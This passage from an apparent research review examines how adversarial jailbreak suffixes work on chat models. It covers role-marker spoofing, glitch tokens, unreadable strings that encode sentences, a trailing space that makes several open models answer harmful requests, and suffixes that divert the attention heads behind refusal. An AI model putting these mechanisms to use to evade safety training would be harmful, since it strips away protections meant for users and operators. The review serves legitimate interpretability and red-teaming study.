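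In the other form, the attack string opens brackets and never closes them. In many examples, the model's answer starts with the unwanted text, closes the brackets and then returns to normal. After one string, the model swore, closed the brackets and apologized for being unable to comply. It seems to have continued the user's message before starting its own. Another model swore and then asked why the user was saying that, as if the user had sworn.

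This is better evidence than a suggestive fragment in the prompt, because the confusion appears in the output. Still, language models learn from code to close open brackets, so closing one doesn't prove that the open bracket caused the swearing. Geiping and colleagues don't report testing this by replacing the open brackets with closed pairs and checking whether the strings still worked.

Later work supports the idea that models can be wrong about who is speaking. Users can't enter the special tokens of a modern chat template, because the tokenizer turns the same characters into several ordinary tokens when a user types them. A model could therefore identify every speaker correctly by looking only at the special tokens. But Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model can also look for anything resembling a turn marker,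 or guess the speaker from the writing style. These cruder rules are almost always right on ordinary training data, so training doesn't correct them. In their tests, models often mistook imitation markers for real ones, especially when the text that followed also suited the supposed speaker. Models differed in whether they relied more on the markers or the text.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the same confusion in models' activations. They put identical web text inside different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the activations. They then applied the classifier to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the correct markers, the classifier rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning, on average. The average was still 85% when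 they marked the entire conversation as user text.

Attacks that imitated a model's reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after another model reworded them to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style. The argument itself hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

Both papers study fluent text that imitates a speaker. They make it more plausible that role cues work, but don't show that a lone "INST" in gibberish works too.

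### Commands and names

A pseudo-instruction is a fragment that looks like a command to the model. Geiping and colleagues found "write repeatedly" and "respond Yes", along with misspelled or foreign-language versions. They think the search picks tokens that describe the task and form a command to do it.

The refund strings suggest another explanation, because they contain many scrambled pieces of the target phrase, such as "course", "glad", "complete" and "bank". Language models tend to repeat words from their prompt, so copying words from the target phrase into the suffix can lower the loss. The target phrase also begins with "Yes", so "Respond Yes" may work because it contains "Yes", even if "respond" contributes nothing. In that case, "Yes" would be a keyword token, and the phrase would only look like a command to a human reader.

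The refund strings also mention an unusual number of people, in fragments like "Caroline asks" and "Ulrich speak offer". Geiping and colleagues call these appeals to authority and suggest that the model's training included too few examples of persuasion. But the name Caroline doesn't suggest authority. In a story or a transcript, a name followed by a verb of speaking introduces a new speaker, so "Caroline asks" could just as well be a role cue. The names could also be filler, since common surnames could often replace the filler tokens in autoprompts.

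### Glitch tokens

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text before they train the model. A phrase repeated across thousands of web pages in that sample may get its own token. If the training text rarely includes the phrase, the model learns almost nothing about the token and can behave bizarrely when it appears. The best-known of these "glitch tokens" is "SolidGoldMagikarp", from the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

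For Llama 2, Geiping and colleagues list "Mediabestanden" (Dutch for "media files"), "oreferrer", "springframework", "WorldCat" and "Webachiv". They suggest that these tokens help bypass the model's intended behavior.

They identified some long, odd tokens that recur in attack strings, but did not count how often each one occurs in Llama 2's training text. It is reasonable to guess that these tokens were rare in training. The claim that their rarity makes the attacks work is stronger, and supporting it would require replacing them with well-trained tokens and checking whether the attacks fail more often than after other replacements.

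### What chance would produce

Geiping and colleagues also counted tokens across all their attack runs. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, frequent tokens included brackets and other punctuation, "INST", the glitch tokens and "cdnjs", from the name of a website that hosts code. They conclude that the tokens are not random, but they don't calculate how often each kind would occur by chance.

By default, they searched over the 25,420 Llama 2 tokens that consist of ASCII characters, which are the basic letters, digits and symbols of an English keyboard. In one experiment, they removed brackets, dots and programming keywords, which left 24,021. The 1,399 removed tokens, which roughly correspond to code, make up 5.5% of the set, so about one in 18 tokens picked at random would be code.

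| Length of random string | Expected code tokens | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 0.4 | 36% |
| 16 tokens | 0.9 | 60% |
| 64 tokens | 3.5 | 97% |

A string of 64 random tokens would nearly always contain some code, so finding some in an attack string means little. The amount is more informative, and some attack strings contain more than chance is likely to explain. One eight-token string that made the model swear contains "RewriteRule", "defn" and a pair of opening brackets, which are at least three code-like tokens. Fewer than 1% of random eight-token strings would have three or more. Geiping and colleagues chose which strings to print, so this example may not be typical, but many of their other strings are similarly full of brackets.

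If tokens were picked at random from the 25,420 ASCII tokens, any particular one would appear 0.4 times on average in a collection of strings with 10,000 tokens in total, but the most frequent one would appear about five times. So even random strings would produce a ranking of frequent tokens, and a reader could usually think of a reason for the one at the top.

A token's recurrence is more convincing when the strings come from other researchers. "cdnjs" also appears in one of the four example suffixes in Wang and Qi (2025), *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*. If those suffixes have about 20 tokens each, a particular token has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in at least one of them.

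Even so, this only shows that the search favors "cdnjs". GCG's gradient step might rank a token with an unusual internal representation highly for almost any target, and the glitch tokens could be favored for the same reason. Strings from failed searches, or strings optimized for meaningless targets, would be a better baseline than random picks. If "cdnjs" were equally frequent in those, we could infer little from its frequency about how successful attacks work.

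The biggest problem with the catalog is that people easily see patterns in noise. Geiping and colleagues accidentally illustrate this by printing a random, unoptimized sample from each vocabulary. One contains the words "hit", "convert" and "press" in a row, followed by the name "Cooper" and the Italian word "dalla". A reader who found these words in an attack string could have reported three commands, a named person and a foreign language. Another sample, made up of symbols, leaves several brackets open.

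### Attacks without code or without letters

If an attack needs a certain kind of fragment, it should fail when the search can't use any. Geiping and colleagues tested this by restricting the search's vocabulary. The table shows their results for attack strings against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each figure is the share of the target text that appeared in the model's answers, averaged over 50 samples, and a range covers several strings.

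| Allowed tokens | Repeat the system prompt | Recite fixed digits | End the reply at once | Promise a refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 69–73% | 100% | 100% | 91–100% |
| Words | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| Symbols without letters | 80% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Non-Latin characters and symbols | 82% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Chinese characters | 63% | – | – | – |
| Single characters | – | 31% | 73–100% | – |

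The symbol-only strings can't contain commands, names, foreign words, "INST" or any of the glitch tokens listed above, but they matched or beat the ASCII strings on three of the four goals. One published symbol-only string makes the model agree to a harmful request.

Symbols reached only 10% for the refund, perhaps because it is hard to make a model produce a particular English sentence without using any of that sentence's words. But this figure and many others in the table each come from a single string, so small differences between them mean little.

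Removing code had a moderate effect. When the goal was to make the model repeat its system prompt, strings without code tokens and strings made of words both did worse than ordinary ASCII strings, but still sometimes worked. Geiping and colleagues write that they "see no evidence that" the strategies they describe "are necessary".

That is correct for each strategy separately, but the experiments don't show that an attack can succeed with none of them. The symbol-only vocabulary still has brackets, which can serve as code or role cues. The vocabulary of words still has commands and names, and the printed strings also include "WriteLine", "filename" and some German and Polish words, so the restriction wasn't very strict. The strategies could substitute for one another.

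The Chinese-only vocabulary excludes the most, since it has no code, brackets or Latin letters. Yet its string meant to make the model repeat its system prompt still contains the characters for "write", "please" and "original text". The non-Latin string contains the Russian word for "above". It is striking that words in two different scripts fit the task so well, but they stand out partly because we know what the strings are for. Such knowledge also helped the people who labeled autoprompt tokens for Rakotonirina and colleagues. The symbol-only string, which has no words, worked about as well as the non-Latin one.

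### Answer formats and a stray space

Some fragments may affect the format of the answer more than the model's willingness to give it. Wang and Qi measured the probability that Llama-2-7B-Chat assigned to each token in 50 target answers. The least probable tokens mostly concerned format, such as "Sure" and "step", rather than the subject of the request. Much of a suffix's effect must therefore be on the answer's format, which can be the same for many requests. This would help explain why one suffix can work for several of them.

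Their example suffixes fit this idea. Across different harmful requests, a suffix containing "Theorem" produced answers that began with "Theorem" and continued in numbered steps, and another containing "ListItem" produced numbered lists.

This suggests a simpler role for code. "ListItem" may just make a list more likely, without giving the model a program to run. Wang and Qi selected these examples, and they don't report testing this by deleting "Theorem" or "ListItem". The test would be easy because the format is visible in the output.

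Lin and colleagues found that even a token with no readable meaning can have such an effect. They added a single space after the chat template, right where the answer begins, and sent 100 harmful requests to each of several open models. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained no typical refusal phrase, a test that agreed with their own reading in 74 of 80 cases.

| Model | Harmful answers without the space | With the space |
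|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Their explanation is that tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a space is rarely a token of its own. In a sample of web text, such a space was most often followed by a number. With the extra space, the affected models often began their answers with a number, which none of them did without it. A number is a natural way to start a list of steps, and a model that starts its answer with a list is not starting it with a refusal.

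The space seems to work because of the text that appeared around it in the training data. It isn't a command and doesn't persuade the model, but if the token had been a word, someone could easily have read a strategy into it.

This effect can't explain the catalog directly, because most of the catalog's strings come from Llama 2, which was immune to it. Users also can't normally put anything after the template.

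### Instruction, keyword or fixed pattern?

A fragment like "write repeatedly" could work in at least three ways. The model might follow it as an instruction. The fragment might be a keyword that makes related words more likely, as "creditors" did for debts in the autoprompt about the painting. Or these exact tokens in this order might push the model toward the target, regardless of their meaning. Changing the fragment can show which explanation is right.

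| Change to "write repeatedly" | If it is an instruction | If it is a keyword | If it is a fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words: "say it over and over" | still works | may work, since the words are related | fails |
| Opposite meaning with the same words: "never write repeatedly" | fails | still works | probably still works |
| Other order with the same meaning: "repeatedly write" | still works | still works | fails |

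In practice, the results would be less tidy, because adding "never" also shifts the later tokens. As with substitutes, a researcher would need to test many paraphrases, and compare them with unrelated phrases of the same length. If paraphrases preserve the attack much more often than unrelated phrases do, the meaning matters.

A fragment could also fall between these types. "Respond Yes" might need the exact token "Yes" but accept any verb before it.

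Geiping and colleagues don't report such tests on their fragments, so their catalog is best read as a list of hypotheses. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested suffixes against a model that returns decisions instead of text. The suffixes almost always stopped working after changes to their key words or word order, which suggests that they act as fixed patterns rather than instructions in that kind of model.

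## Whether gibberish can carry a whole message

A fragment like "write repeatedly" would be at most one piece of a message. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that a string people can't read can hold the content of an entire sentence in a form that language models can use.

### Translating a string back into a sentence

Duan and colleagues treat a string as equivalent to a sentence if a model produces that sentence when asked to translate the string into natural language. Write *S* for the sentence, *x* for a candidate string and *t* for the translation instruction. The search looks for the string that maximizes

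$$\sum_{M}\sum_{t}\log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

where the sums run over several models *M* and several instructions. This is close to the GCG objective, with the sentence in the place of "Sure, here is". The search also swaps tokens much as GCG does. It used two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, so a string had to work for both. The garbled prompts of Melamed, McCabe and colleagues had to meet a different requirement, which was to make the same answers likely as the original prompt.

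One of the sentences is "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." Its unreadable version contains the programming term "preventDefault", the German words "sich" and "durch", and fragments like "ungeureau", but it also keeps eight of the sentence's eleven words: "The", "stock", "price", "GoldMine", "Inc.", "20%", "last" and "week". A person could work out most of its meaning from these.

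The missing words are "of", "increased" and "by". No English word in the string shows whether the price rose or fell, so a model that translates it correctly must get the direction from one of the odd fragments or guess it. A guess would often be right, since "increased by 20%" is a common phrase in business news.

Duan and colleagues had the strings translated back. For short factual sentences, 56% of the translations matched the original exactly, and an automatic classifier labeled 86% as implying it. For short math problems, 66% matched exactly. Many of the strings therefore fail a strict reading of the definition. The test is also not independent, because the search had maximized the probability of these exact translations.

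### Answering questions about an unreadable text

A more informative test uses the strings for something the search didn't optimize. Duan and colleagues gave models an unreadable text followed by a question in plain English. For one dataset, SynContextQA, they had GPT-3.5 invent facts about companies and people that don't exist, so that models couldn't answer from memory. In one example, the company EcoGardens launches a packaging initiative, and the questions ask which company did this and what it launched. The other dataset, SimGSM8K, has 100 fairly easy math word problems.

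For comparison, the models also answered questions about the original text and about a shuffled version, which has the original words in random order with exclamation marks inserted. The table shows the share of correct answers for the five models not used in the search.

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: unreadable | Math: original | Math: shuffled | Math: unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
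| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Average | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The strings work on models they were not made for, including GPT-4o. But the models could already answer over half of the factual questions from the shuffled text. If a text contains only one company name, that name is probably the answer to "Which company?", whatever the order of the words.

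Math problems are harder to solve this way. In one, Carly has 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms, for a total of 49 arms. The unreadable version keeps all three numbers but puts "14" just before "starfish". A model that gave 14 arms to each starfish and 5 to the seastar would get 103.

The models solved twice as many math problems from the unreadable strings as from the shuffled ones. This is the best evidence in the paper that the search adds something, because the shuffled text contains every original word and the unreadable strings have lost some. The strange tokens may supply missing information, for example if one of them stood for "increased". Or the search may have put the remaining words into a more helpful order. In the GoldMine string, for example, "The", "stock" and "price" appear in the right order. Deleting all the strange tokens from the finished strings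 and asking the questions again would help distinguish these explanations, but Duan and colleagues don't report doing this.

They compared their strings with versions of the math problems that kept only the most influential tokens. Llama-3-70B solved 24% of the problems when given 70% of the tokens, and 75% when given the unreadable strings. In the printed example, however, the version with 70% of the tokens omits the number 14, which makes the problem impossible to solve. The low score may be largely due to missing numbers, so it may not rule out the idea that keywords are enough.

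Models don't seem to need chat training to read the strings. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B solved 38% and 42% of the unreadable problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the originals.

### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also used their strings as training data. They started with LIMA, a dataset of about 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, which developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. They used GPT-4 to shorten the instructions, then ran the search to produce an unreadable version of each. They left the answers in ordinary language.

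GPT-4o compared answers from three base models trained on the gibberish with answers from models trained on the readable short instructions. The models trained on gibberish won 49.8% of the comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B. The average is 49.7%, and 50% would mean equal quality.

Instructions matter surprisingly little in this kind of training, so this result is weak evidence that the models learned as much from gibberish instructions as from readable ones. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two models on LIMA's answers and left every instruction empty. These models still won about 43% of comparisons with normally trained ones, while the untrained base models won less than 5%.

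Hewitt and colleagues found a likely reason. Even before this training, Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's correct answer a higher probability than a different instruction's answer 80% of the time. The model could already match instructions with answers, so the training mainly had to make answers of this kind more likely. A win rate near 50% is therefore much less impressive than it looks, because a model trained without instructions can get most of the way to that rate.

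Duan and colleagues included empty instructions as a baseline, along with instructions made of random tokens. The table gives their average scores on MixEval, a benchmark that combines questions from many other tests.

| Model and question type | Readable instructions | Unreadable | Random tokens | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, multiple choice | 54.5% | 55.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, free answer | 58.3% | 55.4% | 44.5% | 46.7% |
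| Gemma-2-9B, multiple choice | 60.7% | 62.3% | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, free answer | 61.6% | 60.3% | 48.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, multiple choice | 72.1% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3-70B, free answer | 80.9% | 79.9% | 63.1% | 66.2% |

On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did best after training with empty instructions, and random tokens also beat both readable and unreadable instructions. For Gemma and Llama-3-70B, unreadable instructions beat empty instructions and random tokens on both multiple-choice and free-answer questions. The advantage was always large only for Llama-3-70B, at 7 to 17 points. On Gemma's free answers, empty instructions came within about a point of unreadable ones. Llama-3-70B also did better with random tokens than with unreadable instructions on one of the component tests, a set of math problems (82.7% against 78.7%).

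So the unreadable instructions probably taught the largest model something that random tokens couldn't, though they may have done so only through the keywords they kept. Training another model on shuffled instructions would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include that baseline.

A further experiment suggests that the strings share something a model can learn. After training on unreadable math problems, models solved 31.8% of new unreadable problems, compared with 20.6% after training on readable ones. They may have learned something fairly simple, such as which kinds of tokens to ignore.

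### How a model might read the strings

Duan and colleagues think that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. To test the filtering, they deleted one token at a time and measured how much this changed the activations from which the model predicts the next token. For a string of *n* tokens, the importance of token *i* is

$$I(x_i) = \lVert h(x_1, \dots, x_n) - h(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n) \rVert_2$$

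where *h* is the list of activations in the last layer at the last position. They then divided each value by the highest in the string. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the math problems, the tokens that also occur in the original text tended to be more important. Most of the others had low values, and above 0.2 the original tokens predominated.

This test deletes tokens, so it is evidence that the model depends more on the original words. It doesn't establish that the model is "filtering out" the others, since many small effects can add up and some of these tokens may be redundant with each other.

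The evidence for the inference step is weaker. Duan and colleagues compared the activations for the readable and unreadable versions of a text as they added the question one token at a time. The activations became much more similar when the important words of the question were added. They interpret this as the model inferring the correct order of the keywords.

The increase in similarity may simply come from using the same question in both cases. Attention only copies information from earlier positions, so the question can't change the activations of the text before it. The increase must therefore come from the positions in the question, where activations might become more similar even if the unreadable text were about something else. Repeating the measurement with an unrelated text would show how much of the effect remains.

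They also converted activations from the middle layers into words. For the scrambled text "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", the resulting words included "receives a salary", which is closer to the original order. But a language model's layers build up a prediction of the next word, and "a salary" naturally follows "receives" here, so the model could predict it without having reordered the sentence.

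### The words were there from the start

The main limit of these experiments is that the search starts from the shuffled words of the original sentence and replaces some of them. Many keywords survive, so the resulting strings are better described as badly damaged sentences than as sentences in a foreign language. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When they started without the original words and banned them from the search, the results were "significantly sub-optimal", though they give no figures.

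The string has to supply the name GoldMine and the figure of 20% because they appear nowhere else. A jailbreak suffix, by contrast, follows a request already written in plain language, so it only has to make the model more likely to agree. It doesn't have to paraphrase a hidden sentence, so there may be nothing to translate.

### Strings that produce a sentence without containing it

*Talking Nonsense* covers a case between these two. It studies 20-token strings, which it calls "LM Babel", that make a chat model write a particular sentence without any accompanying request. As in a jailbreak, the search for a string starts from exclamation marks rather than from the words of the sentence. The 800 target texts came from Wikipedia, news headlines, work emails and a collection of harmful statements.

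The search found strings that made Vicuna-7B reproduce 66% of the Wikipedia sentences exactly, but it succeeded for fewer than 3% of targets made of random tokens. Long targets were also difficult. Whether a string works seems to depend on how plausible the target is under the model, so these strings can't encode arbitrary content.

On average, only about two of a string's 20 tokens also occurred in its target. Strings that shared more tokens with the target didn't succeed noticeably more often (correlation 0.06).

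But counting identical tokens misses related ones. One target is a headline about police in Regina, Canada, searching for a missing 39-year-old woman. Its string contains "Regina", "woman", "Police searching" and "thirty nin". The string for a sentence about a street in Minneapolis contains "Road" and "Minnesota". These are selected examples, but they look much more like garbled summaries than the average overlap suggests.

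One failed string was supposed to produce a sentence about the album "Moskva" by a Russian pop group. It conveyed the topic but not the details, and Vicuna described an album of that name by another Russian band. Another target was about a man named Eric and his oppressive mortgage. Its string contains "Eric", "officially" and "now", all taken from the target, yet Vicuna wrote about cleaning services. Keywords from the target help in some strings, but they aren't enough on their own.

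Some of the most frequent tokens relate to the target's source rather than its subject. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although these words never appear in the targets, and strings for headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". Such tokens may make text of that kind more likely, much as "ListItem" may make a list more likely.

To check whether the order of the tokens has any structure, *Talking Nonsense* uses conditional entropy. It measures how uncertain a token *Y* is when the token before it, *X*, is known:

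$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

The value is lower when each token helps predict the next. It was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the optimized strings and 12.06 for natural prompts, which puts the optimized strings about a fifth of the way from random to natural.

This is weak evidence for anything like grammar. If the search keeps selecting the same brackets and the same "wiki", the entropy will fall below that of random tokens even if the order means nothing. The natural prompts are also an odd standard, because each one is "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target, and that fixed opening makes them more predictable than ordinary text.

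The strings break easily. Changing two or more tokens disabled over 90% of them, and rearranging at least four disabled over 95%. Removing only the punctuation disabled 97%. If the punctuation were just noise around a message, removing it should have had little effect. These counts are strict, though, because the model had to reproduce the target exactly. A string that still conveyed the topic, like the one about the Russian album, would count as broken.

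### Effects without a message

A prompt can also change a model's behavior without conveying anything about the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for standing instructions unrelated to the questions a model must answer. Some were readable, and others were mostly digits, punctuation and clusters of consonants, with just enough English to specify the answer format.

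On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model Qwen3.5-27B got 55.2% right with gibberish prompts and 54.4% with readable but irrelevant ones. The best of several standard prompts reached 41.1%. The gibberish contained no advice about science, so it can't have helped by telling the model how to answer. The English left in the prompts, which was about the answer format, may account for part of the gain.

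The results differed when the goal was to make the model always choose option A. A direct command achieved this for 92.2% of the questions and a readable irrelevant prompt for 99.7%, but gibberish for only 56.7%. In the smallest of the four models, however, gibberish worked more often than the direct command (63.0% versus 51.1%).

The strings in *Talking Nonsense* made models write particular sentences word for word, so Batorski and colleagues go too far when they conclude that steering a model toward a very specific output strictly requires coherent language. They had a language model write the candidate prompts and didn't use gradients, so their search may have been too weak to find better gibberish. Their accuracy results are more relevant to jailbreaks, because they show that a useful effect doesn't require a message that someone could translate.

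### Translating suffixes into readable text

If an unreadable suffix has a meaning, it should be possible to express that meaning in ordinary words and keep the suffix's effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *ASETF* that a language model can convert optimized suffixes into fluent text that still makes chat models comply.

This doesn't prove that the original suffixes meant the same as the translations. Wang and colleagues translated optimized lists of numbers, of the kind that represent tokens inside the model, rather than strings of tokens like those GCG finds. These numbers could take values that belong to no token. The translating model had learned from Wikipedia to produce coherent text and was also given the request, so it could add meaning that wasn't in the numbers. When the researchers trained a translator without the request as context, the text became less fluent but the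 success rate barely fell, so the request alone doesn't explain why the translations worked.

The bigger problem is that many different texts can make a model comply, so a translation may succeed because of its own wording. In that case, it is a new attack string and doesn't explain the old one. Wang and colleagues noticed that translations that stayed close to the original numbers could become incoherent, as one would expect if part of the effect can't be put into words.

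An earlier experiment shows how little the readable version of a prompt can reveal. In *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues optimized lists of numbers to make GPT-2 perform a task, such as classifying film reviews, while also pushing them toward an unrelated text of their choice, such as the instructions for another task. They then converted each list into the nearest token.

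For the film reviews, the resulting text had an average overlap score of 98 out of 100 with the chosen text, and accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%. Someone who read the text would have learned nothing about what the prompt did and might have thought it was for a different task.

This mismatch means that neither a close numerical match nor a successful attack is enough to confirm a translation. But Khashabi and colleagues created it on purpose and used a simpler kind of translation, so their result doesn't show that the translations in *ASETF* are wrong. A translation would be more convincing if several independently trained translators produced texts with the same meaning, and if paraphrases of those texts succeeded and failed on the same requests as the original suffix.

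## What an unreadable suffix changes inside the model

Researchers have measured the effect of a suffix at its own positions, at the template tokens that follow it, and at the last template token, where the model picks the first word of its reply.

The suffix doesn't change the activations at the request's positions, because the request comes first. It can only affect later positions, by changing what they take from the request and by adding information of its own.

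### The refusal direction at the last position

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models. At each layer and template token after the request, they computed the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best.

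To remove the direction from an activation *x*, they subtracted the part of *x* that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

where *r̂* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Models with this change answered harmful requests that they normally refuse. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

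Arditi and colleagues then tested one attack suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refuses and ran each one alone, with the attack suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. The random suffix is a control, because adding any text moves the request further from the answer and may change the activations.

An activation's cosine similarity to the refusal direction is its projection onto that direction divided by its length, so it ranges from −1 to 1. At the last token before the answer, this similarity was high for harmful requests with no suffix and stayed high with random suffixes. With the attack suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

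Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate attention scores and copy different information. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the request. With the attack suffix, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. Random suffixes didn't shift their attention in this way.

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a token that attracts attention takes it away from other tokens. Suppose a request would contribute 5 units of refusal through a head if it received all of that head's attention. With 80% of the attention, it contributes 4 units. If a suffix reduces that share to 10%, the request contributes only 0.5 units, even if the suffix itself has no effect on refusal. The suffix tokens may therefore only need to attract attention in the heads that contribute to refusal, and don't have to encode "do not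 refuse" or "this request is harmless".

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed only one suffix on one model, and that their direction may represent something like danger rather than refusal. They also point out an apparent conflict with *Representation Engineering*, another 2023 paper led by Andy Zou, which found that attack suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. The model would then still represent the request as harmful but no longer refuse it.

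### What happens at the suffix's own positions

Part of each layer processes every position separately. It contains thousands of units, often called neurons, which respond to different inputs. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) examined whether garbled prompts activate the same units as readable ones.

The experiments used two base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, and simple factual tasks such as naming the continent a place belongs to. AutoPrompt generated the garbled prompts, which were five tokens long. These prompts produced more correct answers than human-written ones (43% against 30% in the smaller model, and 46% against 29% in the larger one), although their perplexity was roughly 70 times as high.

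Kervadec and colleagues compared the units activated by human-written prompts, AutoPrompt's prompts and optimized lists of numbers, scoring the overlap between pairs of prompts from 0 to 100. The overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same kind, but only between 13 and 26 for prompts of different kinds. Among prompts of the same kind, pairs with more overlap gave the same answer more often, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.66. For pairs of a human-written prompt and an AutoPrompt prompt, the correlation was only 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger one. A garbled prompt can evidently lead to the same answer as a readable one without activating many of the same units.

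Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have a distinct pathway for unnatural text. To find out what it responds to, they picked the units most typical of each kind of prompt and recorded which Wikipedia tokens activate them most. The tokens that most activated the units typical of human prompts were nearly all ordinary words. For the units typical of AutoPrompt's prompts in the smaller model, many were programming terms such as "handler", "iterator" and "json".

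This resembles Geiping and colleagues' idea that attack strings make a model behave as if it were reading code. But only four units in each model met the criteria for being typical of AutoPrompt's prompts, and in the larger model their lists contained many more ordinary words. The low overlap may also come from the wording, since human-written prompts for the same task are paraphrases that share many words, and different words activate different units. Kervadec and colleagues didn't test chat models, and they say they can't explain how units that respond to code would help a model name a continent.

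*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) reports a related result in small classifiers that flag unsafe text, where independently optimized strings converged on a small set of interpretable neurons.

### From the suffix to the template tokens

Nearly all attacks on Gemma 2 failed when Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the path from the suffix to the template tokens. The attacks still failed almost every time when they also fixed the first token of the answer, using blank space, punctuation or "Sure". The suffix therefore seems to do more than make the model start its answer with "Sure" instead of an apology.

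They then started the model's answer with a full phrase of agreement. For most suffixes, blocking the path still made more than 60% of the attacks fail. After such an opening, models also complied more often when the prompt had a GCG suffix than when it had a row of exclamation marks. So a suffix does more than produce the target phrase, even though GCG optimizes only for that phrase.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. They reran the failed prompt, but replaced what attention delivered to its template tokens with the values from the successful attack. In most cases the model complied, even though the successful suffix was not in the prompt, so a few vectors at the template positions could replace the suffix. Extending the replacement to the first tokens of the answer increased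 compliance only slightly.

The model therefore doesn't need to keep attending to the suffix while it writes. By the time the answer begins, the template positions hold most of the relevant information, with the contributions of about 20 suffix tokens already mixed together.

Neither experiment shows that the suffix conveys information, however. If a researcher blocks attention to the suffix, that attention shifts to other tokens, including those in the request. The attack may then fail because something from the suffix is missing, or because the content of the request again influences the model. The copied values are ambiguous in the same way because they combine a strong contribution from the suffix with a weak one from the request.

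### How much of the signal comes from the suffix

An attention score is a poor measure of a token's influence, because a token with a high score may contribute very little, or other tokens may cancel out its contribution. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured what they call dominance, which accounts for the contributions themselves.

In a given layer, head *h* copies a list of numbers from token *i* to position *j*. Call this list *Y*<sub>i→j</sub><sup>(h)</sup>. It depends on both the attention score and the activation at token *i*. The layer's total attention output at position *j*, written *Y*<sub>j</sub>, is the sum over all tokens and heads. The dominance of a group of tokens *T* is

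$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in T}\sum_{h} Y_{i \to j}^{(h)},\; Y_j \right\rangle}{\lVert Y_j \rVert^2}$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product and *j* is the last template token. Dominance measures how much of the total comes from the group, and the values for all tokens in the prompt add up to 1.

In an invented example with two numbers per list, the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the request has 0.25. The second numbers cancel, so they don't affect dominance. Dominance can go above 1 or below 0 when contributions oppose each other, so it isn't quite a percentage. If the suffix contributes (5, 0) and the request contributes (−1, 0), the total is again (4, 0), but the values are 1.25 and −0.25.

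Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six types of suffix, all about 20 tokens long, on the same 30 harmful requests.

| Type | Content |
|---|---|
| Random | Unrelated words or characters |
| Pointless | An irrelevant statement, such as a fact about wombat droppings |
| Styling | An instruction about form, such as explaining things for a five-year-old |
| Benign injection | A forceful order to start with something harmless, such as a greeting |
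| Adversarial injection | A forceful order to start by agreeing and to cooperate |
| GCG | 100 unreadable suffixes |

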